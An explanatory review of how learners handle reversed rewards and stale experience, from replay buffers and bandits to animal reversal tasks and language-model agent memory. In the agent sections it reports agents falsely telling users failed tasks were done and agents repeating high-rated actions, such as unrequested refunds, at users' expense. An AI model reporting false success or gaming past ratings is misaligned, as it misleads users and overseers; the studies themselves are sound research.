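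After a reversal, most of these samples still carry the old rewards. If a full buffer holds $N$ transitions, new ones outnumber old ones only after $N/2$ steps, and the last of the old ones leaves after $N$. Until then the agent sees a penalty in the environment and keeps rehearsing the reward that used to be there. (Language-model agents that retrieve old tool calls have a related problem.)

A large buffer retains stale experience, which interferes with the new. A smaller buffer reduces this interference, but it soon contains only experience from places the agent has visited lately, and the network forgets what it knew about everywhere else, although most of that was still correct. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) call this the interference-forgetting dilemma in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*.

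### A test of self-discovered learning rules

Which learning method appears to adapt best can depend on the size of the buffer. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search rather than designed by hand. The rule carries its own memory from one update of the agent to the next, and Luo wanted to know whether that memory helps or hinders when conditions change.

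Most of the tests used Catch, a game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Each run lasted 174,000 interactions, with an unannounced change halfway through. On Luo's scale, random play in the original game scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

When the sign of the reward flipped, so that the agent had to miss the ball, all three learners in the test recovered almost completely. Disco103 and a version of it whose memory was frozen before the change both finished at 1.000, and A2C, a standard hand-designed method, finished at 0.998. A2C recovered faster, averaging 0.90 over the whole period after the change, compared with about 0.71 for the two versions of Disco103.

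Missing the ball is also much easier than catching it. Judging by the random-play score, a randomly moving paddle catches the ball about one time in eight, so after the flip it would earn the reward seven times in eight. That is about 0.86 on the original scale, more than Disco103 averaged while relearning. The test shows that visible rewards are enough to overturn a learned policy, but it is an easy test of how well an agent finds a new one.

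Other reversals were harder. When Luo mirrored the observations from left to right and left the rewards unchanged, Disco103 still finished at 0.992, but A2C reached only 0.326. Luo also reversed the effects of the actions and compared Disco103 with DQN, which Luo had not included in the sign-reversal test. The next table gives the results from 18 runs of each learner.

| Learner, after the actions reverse | Average score after the change | Final score | Mean interactions to reach 0.8 |
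|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Reached in 1 run of 18 |
| DQN, buffer of 28,672 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 31,200 |
| DQN, buffer emptied at the change | 0.88 | 0.93 | 9,600 |
| Disco103 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 46,300 |

With its original buffer, DQN does far worse than Disco103. It recovers faster with a buffer the same size as Disco103's, and faster still with an emptied buffer. These differences are consistent with the time it takes for new transitions to replace old ones. If DQN stores every interaction, the large buffer held 87,000 old transitions when the rewards changed, and they outnumbered the new ones for the next 50,000 interactions. In the smaller buffer, no old transitions remained after 28,672 interactions, shortly before the average run reached a score of 0.8.

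When Luo moved the reward instead of reversing the actions, the gap between the two methods again depended on the buffer. Disco103's average score was 0.48 higher than DQN's with the large buffer and 0.07 higher with the matched one, but 0.09 lower when DQN started afresh with an empty buffer. Disco103 had the best final score in all three comparisons. Emptying the buffer also required knowing when the change would come, so that result indicates how much a prompt and accurate signal of the change would help DQN, which could not produce one itself.

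### How many failures are enough?

An agent can respond much faster if it considers from the start that a reversal might happen. Suppose it chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward on 75% of trials and the other on 25%, and that the two sometimes trade places without notice. The agent has been choosing the better one. A single missing reward proves little, because even the better option fails on a quarter of trials. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of a reversal by

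$$\frac{P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{reversed})}{P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{not reversed})} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3$$

Each reward the agent receives divides the odds by 3. If the odds start at 1 to 49 (a probability of 2%), a run of missing rewards changes them as follows.

| Missing rewards in a row | Odds of a reversal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
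| 2 | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| 3 | 27 to 49 | 36% |
| 4 | 81 to 49 | 62% |

The agent should switch once a reversal is more likely than not, which takes four unrewarded trials in a row or, if some trials are rewarded, four more unrewarded trials than rewarded ones. After a real reversal, the old option is unrewarded on 75% of trials and rewarded on 25%, so the excess of unrewarded trials grows by an average of 0.5 per trial, and the agent takes eight trials on average to switch.

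This calculation assumes that any reversal came before the run of failures. If a reversal instead has a 2% chance of happening before each trial, the four probabilities rise to 6%, 20%, 44% and 71%, and the agent still needs four failures.

Strong confidence in the old rule delays the Bayesian agent only slightly. If it starts out believing that the chance of a reversal is one in a million, 13 failures in a row are enough to change its mind, whereas the averaging agent needed 1,001 penalties after 1,000 rewards. The averaging agent treats every reward, old or new, as evidence about one fixed value. The Bayesian agent also considers the hypothesis that the rule recently reversed, and its old successes don't count against that hypothesis. However, it has to know what that hypothesis predicts, because a kind of reversal it had not considered would fit neither hypothesis.

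An agent needs fewer failures to detect a reversal when the feedback is clearer. If the right choice is rewarded on 80% of trials and the wrong one on 20%, each failure multiplies the odds of a reversal by 4, and three in a row are enough to detect it. If the rates are 100% and 0%, a single missing reward proves that a reversal has happened.

### Humans, macaques and rats

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long used such tasks, known as reversal learning tasks, to study how flexibly people and animals behave. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, gave the 100%/0% version to 32 people and three macaques. The best strategy is to repeat a choice that earned a reward and switch after one that did not. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. Most people made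 one unavoidable mistake at each reversal and corrected it on the next trial, while the macaques tended to adjust over several trials.

A simple stay-or-switch rule best described the humans' choices, while a model that updates values gradually best described the macaques'. The macaques therefore behaved more like the agent with a small step size, even though a single failure gave them all the information they needed. The study included only three macaques, so it cannot show how far this result generalizes to others.

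The macaques' slowness does not seem to come from a missing error signal. Sang and colleagues scanned the brains of people and macaques and found that activity tracked prediction errors in largely the same regions. They also trained a classifier to predict the best strategy's next choice from the macaques' brain activity. It was right 86% of the time, against 63% by chance, and its predictions matched the best strategy more closely than the animals' own choices did. Sang and colleagues suggest that the two species differ more in how the prefrontal cortex uses the error to guide the next choice than in how they compute it.

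Another 37 people, but no macaques, did the 75%/25% version. As a benchmark, Sang and colleagues simulated agents that always switch after one, two, three or four missing rewards in a row. Switching after two earned the most. This is sooner than in the calculation above, and it would make sense for a Bayesian agent only if the chance of a reversal was at least 10% beforehand. A mistaken switch also loses little reward in this task, since the player can soon switch back.

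People chose the better option on 71.6% of trials, slightly less than the two-failure rule's 73.9%. They did worse than the rule just before a reversal and better on the third trial after one. This pattern would fit people who sometimes switch after a single failure, which lets them respond sooner to a real reversal but also makes them leave the better option when nothing has changed.

Rats can do a similar task. In *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility* (2025), 54 people and 11 rats chose between an option rewarded on 80% of trials and one rewarded on 20%, and these probabilities swapped after eight correct choices in a row. People completed 4.4 reversals per 100 trials and rats completed 2.6. A player who always knew the better option could complete about 12. The count reflects steadiness as well as speed, because a player who abandons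 the better option after one unrewarded trial has to start the run of eight again. In both species, individuals that repeated rewarded choices more often completed more reversals.

An older explanation of why reversal tasks are hard is that the animal has to suppress a response that used to be rewarded. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* (2026) describes a newer explanation, in which the animal has to learn that the task has two or more hidden states and then infer which one it is in. This is the same as the hidden-mode problem. An animal that has learned both modes can update the values of both options at once, without relearning each separately.

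This kind of inference can also fail. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Uncertainty*, Ez-zizi, Farrell and colleagues (2023) showed people patches of black and white dots. Participants had to learn from rewards which shape to choose when a patch was light overall and which to choose when it was dark. The patches were so ambiguous that people could tell light from dark only about 65% of the time. For 12 of the 24 participants in the first experiment, the correct shapes swapped halfway through without warning.

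A missing reward can now mean either that the participant misjudged the patch or that the rule changed. A participant who always followed their impression of the patch would earn a reward on 65% of trials before the swap and 35% after it. Each missing reward therefore multiplies the odds of a reversal by only 1.86. If those odds start at 1 to 49, it would take seven missing rewards in a row to make a reversal more likely than not.

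Participants still detected the swap. A simple learner that treats its impression of the patch as correct and updates only the value for that impression matched their choices better than a Bayesian learner that also uses the reward to reconsider what it saw. In earlier theoretical work that Ez-zizi and colleagues build on, this Bayesian learner failed to adapt to a reversal unless the patches were fairly clear. Its hypotheses don't include a change of rule, so when an expected reward does not arrive, it can conclude that it misread the patch and keep the old rule.

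### Stored values and planning

Most of the agents described so far had to experience an action's new rewards before they changed their estimate of it. An agent with a model of its environment can sometimes change its estimate without trying the action again. If it knows that the action leads to a certain outcome, and learns separately that the outcome has lost its value, it can work out that the action is no longer worthwhile.

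Psychologists test for this with outcome-devaluation experiments. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After a few such sessions, the injected rats refused the pellets. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start of the test, although pressing had never brought them a pellet they disliked.

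The final test contains no reward so that the rats cannot learn the lever's new value during it. Their response still depended on outside feedback they had received earlier. Training had taught them that the lever produced pellets, and the injections had taught them that pellets were now followed by nausea. The rats combined these two facts themselves. If the experimenters had spoiled the pellets in the dispenser and never let the rats taste one, the rats would have had no reason to press less.

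Long practice can remove this ability. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the pellets sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second. The overtrained rats acted like an agent that looks up a stored value for pressing the lever without considering what the lever produces. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that this shift happens because the brain has both systems and follows the one it has more confidence in. Stored values become more reliable with practice, so they gradually take over, but the brain's confidence in them is out of date after a reversal.

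Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe a similar test for machines. The environment has two end points, with rewards of 4 and 2. After the agent has learned to head for the first, the experimenters lower its reward to 1 and keep the agent in a small zone around that end point while it continues training. They then place the agent anywhere in the environment and see where it goes. An agent that plans with an accurate model should head for the second end point from almost everywhere, even from places it has not visited since the change.

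Several well-known agents that learn a model with neural networks, including MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer, failed this test in earlier studies. One reason is the interference-forgetting dilemma. If the replay buffer is large, the model keeps predicting a reward of 4, so the agent plans a route to the wrong place, but if the buffer is small, the model forgets the route to the second end point.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose deleting old experience only where new experience has arrived. Their agent first explores at random to learn which states are a few moves apart. Then, each time it stores a new transition in a neighbourhood that already has enough, it discards the oldest one there. With this change, versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better. The researchers note that random exploration may not be enough to learn the distances in more complex environments.

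The method also relies on the change being local. In the test, the second end point was still worth 2, so the agent was right to keep its old records of it. If that value had dropped to 0.5 at the same time, the agent would still have kept those records and planned a route to the worse end point.

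## Why do language-model agents keep acting on stale experience?

The developers of a language-model agent usually leave the parameters of the underlying model fixed, so the agent learns only through the text it reads before it acts. In the notation of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, slightly simplified, the agent's output is

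$$y = \pi_\theta\big([x;\, M(x)]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the new task, $M(x)$ is the stored experience the agent retrieves for it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Because $\theta$ never changes, the agent's policy changes only when its stored experience does, so a reward reversal that adds nothing to the memory leaves the policy unchanged.

### Conversations, notes and skills

The simplest store of experience is the conversation itself, where the model can reread its earlier actions and their results word for word. An agent can also write a memory file, which the surrounding software loads into the conversation at the start of each new session. If the notes become too long to load in full, the software retrieves the few that best match the task. A skill is a stored procedure, such as a script the agent wrote for one task and runs again for the next.

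Notes and skills take up less space than full records, but they leave out much of the evidence behind them. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, warns that procedures "abstract away the evidence that justified them". *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses the term "skill drift" for skills that become stale. Version numbers would make stale records easier to find, but according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), developers rarely add them to records of tool use.

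The search for matching notes usually works by similarity. An encoder turns the new request $q$ and each stored request $q_i$ into lists of numbers, $v(q)$ and $v(q_i)$, and the software ranks the notes by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q, q_i) = \frac{v(q) \cdot v(q_i)}{\lVert v(q) \rVert \, \lVert v(q_i) \rVert}$$

This formula uses only the two texts, so if the world changes but the texts don't, every note keeps its score and rank.

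Similarity also fails to separate an old fact from its replacement when the memory contains both. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on facts that had changed over the years, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. Every version of that fact names Sagan, so they all match the question about equally well. Cosine search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions, and a standard keyword search did for 59%.

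Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. This did not always improve the answers, because the outdated version was still among the five statements the language model read. One model's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%, while another's rose from 61% to 68%. When Murshed also showed the models the year of each statement, both answered about 95% of the questions correctly.

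Dating the notes in an agent's memory helps only if somebody has recorded the new fact. After a hidden change, the memory contains nothing newer than the stale note, so sorting by date would still put that note first. In Ren and Zhang's tests of silent changes, which include the misdirected dinner payment, the success rate of an agent with retrieval memory fell from 83% to 18%.

### Experience-following

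Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents tend to repeat the action recorded in a note they retrieve, though they could in principle decide not to rely on it. The study covered three agents: one that queried hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

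Reusing stored output helps when the output is right and spreads errors when it is wrong. A driving agent succeeded in 41% of cases with a fixed memory of correct examples. Its success rate was 32% when it stored everything it did, including its mistakes, and 51% when the researchers compared each output with the correct answer and stored only the good ones.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deletes a note once the agent has retrieved it a minimum number of times and its average usefulness is below a threshold. With an accurate evaluator, this usually improved performance further. After a reversal, though, the rule would have the same weakness as the plain average of past rewards. If a note has helped 50 times and the threshold is one half, it must fail more than 50 times before it is deleted. The rule also needs an evaluator that can detect the failures. When a language model's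 judgments of usefulness replaced comparison with the correct answers, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 61% to 53%.

In these tests, the correct answer to each task stayed the same. *Experience Rot* examines how much experience-following hurts performance when the correct answer changes.

### A reversed priority scale

The researchers built three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each has two versions, A and B, that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar stores an event's participants in a field called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. The services accept outdated requests with the same acknowledgement as correct ones, but the agent can always call another tool to read what the service stored.

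The change to the task list's priorities is a true reversal. Priority 1 is the highest and 4 the lowest in version A, while 1 is the lowest and 4 the highest in version B. The tool definition, the description that the model sees, is identical in both versions. It specifies a whole number from 1 to 4, described only as "Priority level." If an agent that learned on version A is now using version B and a user asks it to give a task the highest priority, it writes 1, which assigns the lowest priority, and receives the usual acknowledgement.

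As with the dinner payment, the change is in the transition dynamics, and the best of the four actions is now the worst. An agent that suspected the reversal could correct for it without any trials by subtracting its old value from 5. Real software has such disagreements too. In the task manager Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

Agents with experience first complete a task themselves, and the researchers discard failed attempts. These agents then receive a second task of the same kind in the same conversation. Both tasks use the same version when the agent's experience is valid, and different versions when it is out of date. Novices receive only the second task. The researchers tested every version change in both directions, using six models: Inkling, Qwen3.8-Flash, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B. They ran 12,624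 episodes in total and excluded 136, nearly all because the agent never completed the first task.

In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, which the agent had learned from the user's earlier request. The table gives the share of final tasks that each group completed correctly.

| What changes between versions | Novices | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
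|---|---|---|---|
| Whether priority 1 or 4 is the highest | 60% | 100% | 19% |
| Whether day 0 is Monday or Sunday | 65% | 100% | 27% |
| Whether January is month 1 or month 0 | 70% | 100% | 31% |
| Whether event length is in minutes or seconds | 58% | 99% | 15% |
| All four | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Novices had to guess. They succeeded every time when January was month 1, as they usually assume, and 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with out-of-date experience always tried the old meaning first, so their first attempt was wrong. The 23% that succeeded must have noticed the error and corrected it.

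Relying on experience is still reasonable in this setting if changes are rare. If a change occurs with probability $p$, an experienced agent succeeds with probability $1.00 - 0.77p$, which is higher than the novices' 0.63 when $p$ is below about 0.48.

That defence does not work when the documentation is complete, because a novice can then look up the answer and nearly always succeeds. When the documentation explained the priority scale, novices set the right priority in 97% of runs and agents with out-of-date experience in 36%. In some tests, the tool definition listed the current field names or values, so agents did not have to look them up. All but one or two novices used them correctly, but agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 49% of those runs.

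### Fewer lookups and false reports of success

The experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation. Every novice searched it before writing anything when it was the only source of the field names, and 70% did when a number had changed its meaning. Never more than 6% of experienced agents did so, whether or not their experience was valid.

The agent also usually told the user that a failed task was done. With complete documentation, it did so in 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience. With incomplete documentation, it did so in 405 of 438 failed runs, and in only 12 did it warn that the change had not taken effect. A user who relied on these reports would have had little reason to correct the agent, and the agent could have stored the failed call as another success.

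Agents that read back what the service had stored usually recovered. When the tool definition listed the current fields or values, 97 agents used the old form and then read back the result, and 94 of them corrected the error. Another 184 used the old form without reading back the result, and 183 of them failed. Much of the difference between models comes from whether they read back their writes. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every write and completed all of these tasks, while MiniMax-M3 never did and completed 5%.

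### More experience and other forms of memory

Further practice made the agents worse at handling a change. Their success rate with out-of-date experience was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Checking less after a run of successes can be reasonable, because each unchanged task is some evidence that the service seldom changes. But even after a single success, these agents looked things up in only 4% of runs, and after ten they never did.

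The researchers then stored the experience in other ways. They had the user mention some information in the first task, such as which two people were on a review panel, and refer back to it in the second, so that the agents would need their memory.

| Where the experience is stored | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% |
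| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% |
| Skill, with a note | 91% | 61% |

At most 10% of these runs succeeded without the earlier task, so the memory was useful even after a change. The agents still remembered who was on the panel but put those people in the wrong field. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, where a memory suits the kind of task at hand but contains an assumption that no longer holds. Discarding the whole memory would therefore lose useful information along with the error.

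### Warnings, instructions and checks

If an agent reuses an old call only because it has no reason to doubt that call, a warning should be enough to stop it. The researchers tried several additions to conversations that contained out-of-date experience.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task, complete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
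| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | Not tested | 4.0 |
| The same instruction, in the user's request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |
| Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | Not tested | 4.6 |

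The agents received a notice that the service had changed, with directions to the new documentation, but almost none read it. Instructing them to read the documentation worked when the instruction was in the request, but made matters worse when it was in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. Agents obeyed the system-prompt instruction in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. A likely reason it did harm is that they had filled the conversation with documentation for the old version and then relied on that.

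When the documentation lacked the answer, an agent could still find the mistake by reading back the stored task, which showed "Lowest" where the user had asked for the highest priority. This took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent with valid experience.

Some agents ignored the evidence even when the service returned it. When each write returned the stored object, 77 failures remained. In 59 of them, the agent received an object with the wrong contents and made no further attempt.

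Researchers who write an agent's history by hand may miss the problem. *Experience Rot* replaced the agent's own earlier task with a handwritten one that included a read-back, and success with out-of-date experience rose from 46% to 88%. When the handwritten task had no read-back, success was 58%. With the read-back included, the agents imitated the check along with the call, and 84% of them read back their next write.

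The experiment does not show how often such failures happen outside the laboratory. The services were artificial, the tasks were short, and each change affected one detail, whereas real updates often change several things at once and may produce errors that reveal them. All six models ran in the same minimal program, and none was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. In the tests with incomplete documentation, the user had also stated the old rule explicitly, so the agent had more reason to trust it than if it had inferred it by trial and error. The researchers preregistered their predictions for most conditions, but not for these tests.

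### Copying, judgement and raw records

*Experience Rot* does not claim to establish why agents stop checking. One explanation is that the model imitates its earlier behavior in the conversation. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier text when it produces the next word or word fragment. They found that the model paid unusual attention to the same position in its previous responses, as if following them line by line. Attention to previous responses grew as the conversation got longer.

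When Wan and colleagues periodically deleted all but the latest part of the history, the average score of the small model Qwen3-8B across eight environments rose from 54 to 69, even though it had less information. This is what one would expect if the model had been copying from old turns, though attention patterns don't prove that it was.

Imitation also fits the effect of the written histories, and it fits how often agents repeated an old field without having outdated instructions to follow. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks involving a renamed field or a changed structure, the agent had never looked at the documentation, yet it repeated the old field in 61% of those runs. But word-for-word imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also failed in new sessions where they saw only a note.

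Another possibility is that agents do not separately judge whether their experience is still valid. Agents with valid experience referred to the earlier task before their first write in 24% of runs, and agents with out-of-date experience did so in 25%. In one failed run, Inkling wrote, "I already know from the docs that priority 1 is the highest." In a GLM run, the model noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool definition and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

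Other studies have found that agents neglect newer information even after retrieving it. In the hardest tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes included the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for local resources in Seattle. The old address ranks first among the retrieved memories, the best Austin memory ranks tenth, and the agent begins its answer with advice about Seattle.

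Agents may also rely on a high score in a record without checking what the score was for. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models records of past actions and the feedback on them. In over 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, repeated what had scored well at the expense of a user or another party. One example is a customer-service agent that offers unrequested refunds because past refunds earned good ratings. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the rate might differ for agents that draw on their own experience.

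The form in which experience is stored also affects how much agents rely on it. Zhao and colleagues compared raw experience (full records of successful attempts) with condensed experience (summaries and rules of thumb). They tested 13 models in nine environments and altered the stored text to see whether behaviour changed. Emptying the raw records or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks usually lowered success a great deal. Corrupting the summaries, or even replacing them with strings of symbols, often made almost no difference. Neither kind of experience mattered much for questions the model could answer from its training.

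Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents neglect summaries: many are too vague to guide an action, the models give more weight to the task in progress, and some tasks need no experience. This could help explain why out-of-date experience did more damage in the conversation than in notes. Agents can still benefit from notes, though. In *Experience Rot*, a valid memory file raised success from 7% to 99%, probably because it contained exact names and fields instead of general advice.

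Summaries can also mislead agents. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent completed without a summary but failed with one. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, about three in ten of these failures happened because the agent followed outdated assumptions about a page instead of inspecting it. The proportion was lower for two Qwen models, which the summaries more often distracted from the task.

### When the agent can see that it failed

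*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) examines how agents behave when an outdated action visibly fails. Agents had three groups of tools for the same scheduling work. Only one group was reliable at a time, and failed calls returned an error message. The reliable group could change without notice at three points in a 90-turn run, while the tool descriptions stayed the same.

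GPT-5.5 adapted by calling several groups at once. It completed 87% of turns after the reliable group changed to one that had never worked before, although it wasted many calls. Gemini-3.5-flash-lite completed 39% and left out the reliable group in more than half of its turns. Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. On a scale where 1 means every call after every change went to the reliable group, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and deepseek-v4-pro from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models hardly improved. The instruction would not help with the reversed priority scale, because the service there never reports a failure.

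Memory can also help an agent stop acting on stale experience, provided the agent updates its record of what no longer works. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counted how often agents used commands that a change had made invalid. Persistent memory reduced this from 0.93 to 0.44 times per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but increased it from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Do people vary their behaviour more?

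People also persist with familiar methods. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins found that people who had solved several problems one way kept using that method when a simpler one was available. This similarity does not show that language-model agents persist for the same reason.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on 20 new text games with hidden and sometimes absurd rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Li and colleagues then compared the behaviour of the three highest-scoring people in each game with that of Claude Opus 5, which was given memory or instructions in six different ways. This comparison used only the games that stayed identical between attempts.

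On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a player's actions in consecutive attempts averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people reached a new personal best on the next attempt 13 times out of 39 (33%), and agents 52 times out of 238 (22%). The comparison favours people because it includes only the best human players but all of the agents' runs, and choosing players by their highest score also selects for those who reached new bests. The average human participant's best score was lower than that of all but one of the agents. The rules of the games never changed, so the result concerns the willingness to try something else, not the detection of a reversal.

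Li and colleagues also found that full records sometimes worked better than processed lessons. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the history of earlier attempts led to more improvement than any of the methods that turned it into rules or workflows, though two of those methods reached higher scores with Claude Opus 5. The content of the records may explain why the full conversation did the most harm in *Experience Rot*. The earlier conversations there ended in success, whereas a history of attempts at a game includes failures that can correct a false belief.

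One run shows how a lesson drawn from experience can keep an agent from gathering later evidence against that lesson. In a game about making gems, an agent combined two valuable stones, jade and opal, and got worthless slag. The agent's method rewrites its instructions between attempts, and the new instructions prohibited combining stones of that value or higher. The agent stopped trying these combinations, although at least one would have worked.

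## How can an agent's own behaviour hide the change?

The problem in the gem game is general, because an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. Even if it can read every reward it earns, a change that affects only actions its policy avoids does not appear in its data.

### Favoured and avoided actions

Suppose an agent has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, and has learned both values. It takes the better action on 99% of steps and picks between the two at random on the other 1%, which is a common way to keep exploring. Half of those random picks are the better action, so the agent tries the worse one about once in 200 steps.

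A fall in the favoured action's reward from 1 to −1 is the same size as a rise in the avoided action's reward from 0 to 2. With a step size of 0.1, the agent needs seven trials of the altered action in either case before its preference reverses.

| Change | Trials needed | Average number of steps | Reward lost in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured action falls from 1 to −1 | 7 | About 7 | About 7 |
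| Avoided action rises from 0 to 2 | 7 | 1,400 | About 1,400 |

The wait can be much longer than average, with a 5% chance that the agent doesn't try the avoided action in 600 steps. If it has stopped exploring, it will never find the improvement. Many learners explore less as training goes on. In *GLOVE*, an agent with a simple overwriting rule never retried an avoided move in 381 actions.

The agent gets evidence of the fall at once, but may be slow to recognise it if its rewards are noisy. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated agents to work together. One saw the colour of a goal and sent a message, and the other read the message and moved towards a landmark. Halfway through training, the landmark farthest from the original goal became the new target. A detector that tracked sudden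 movements in the smoothed returns raised an alarm an average of 251 episodes after the switch, but it had raised about 11 false alarms before it. The same statistical test on the raw returns detected the change in only one of three runs, more than 18,000 episodes late.

### Why exploration has to continue

An agent can find improvements sooner by exploring more, but each trial of a worse action costs it some reward. In the example above, let $q$ be the share of steps on which the agent tries the avoided action. As long as that action is worse, each trial loses 1, which adds up to at most about $qT$ over $T$ steps. Once the action has improved, the agent needs $7/q$ steps on average to switch to it and loses about 1 on each. The total is

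$$qT + \frac{7}{q}$$

This is smallest when $q = \sqrt{7/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{7T}$. Over a million steps, the agent should try the avoided action about once every 378 steps and can expect to lose up to about 5,300.

A better method could reduce the constant but not the square root. Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved this in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* for the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of that arm. They measured regret against an agent that always knows which arm is currently best. In a bandit that never changes, the regret of good algorithms grows only as $\log T$, because they soon stop trying the worse arms.

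The proof starts with such an unchanging bandit and one of its poor arms. It divides the $T$ steps into equal epochs and constructs modified bandits in which the poor arm becomes the best one during a single epoch. If an epoch lasts about $T/N$ steps, an agent that tries this arm $N$ times in total, with $N$ much smaller than $T$, tries it only about once in a typical epoch. That is too little evidence to detect the improvement reliably, so the agent misses most of its benefit.

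Let $R$ be the agent's expected regret in the unchanging bandit and $R^*$ its expected regret when the improvement happens in a randomly chosen epoch. Provided the agent tries the poor arm more than a few times but not on a large share of steps,

$$R^* \geq C\,\frac{T}{R}$$

where $C$ depends on the rewards but not on $T$. A small regret in the unchanging bandit therefore forces a large one when something changes, and at least one of the two must be $\sqrt{CT}$ or more. Ignoring constants, an agent with a regret of 14 over a million unchanging steps (the logarithm of a million) can have a regret of about 72,000 if an arm improves, whereas a balanced agent can keep both near 1,000.

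A large difference between the arms doesn't remove this loss, because a large improvement in an arm can't help the agent until it tries that arm. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) cites the theorem as the reason no algorithm can adaptively get faster rates from large differences without knowing when the changes happen.

UCB-1, a standard bandit algorithm, explores poor arms less and less often. It adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and chooses the arm with the highest sum. The bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\log t / N}$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the arm. The number of times the agent tries a poor arm therefore grows in proportion to $\log t$. If that number is $10 \ln t$, for example, an agent that tries the arm at step one million will next try it about 105,000 steps later.

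Garivier and Moulines also tested UCB-1 in a simulation with three arms. The first two gave a reward with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The third gave a reward with a probability of 0.4, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when this rose to 0.9. UCB-1 found the improvement quickly because its estimate for the third arm was still fairly uncertain. After step 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the first arm. It had plenty of evidence that the third arm had become worse, because it kept choosing that arm, but its plain average changed too slowly.

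Their sliding-window version corrects both problems by counting only recent plays. Old rewards drop out of the average, and an arm's bonus rises when the window contains few plays of it, so the agent has to try it again. If the designer knows roughly how many changes to expect and sets the window accordingly, the regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

### Scheduled probes

Newer methods often combine an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains why this combination also needs forced exploration. In a run of $T$ steps, a good detector needs about $\log T$ rewards from the changed arm to detect the change. An ordinary algorithm tries a poor arm only about $\log T$ times in the whole run, so collecting enough rewards after a change could take time proportional to $T$. Forcing about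 $\sqrt{T \log T}$ trials of each arm keeps the delay to a fraction of the run that shrinks as $T$ grows.

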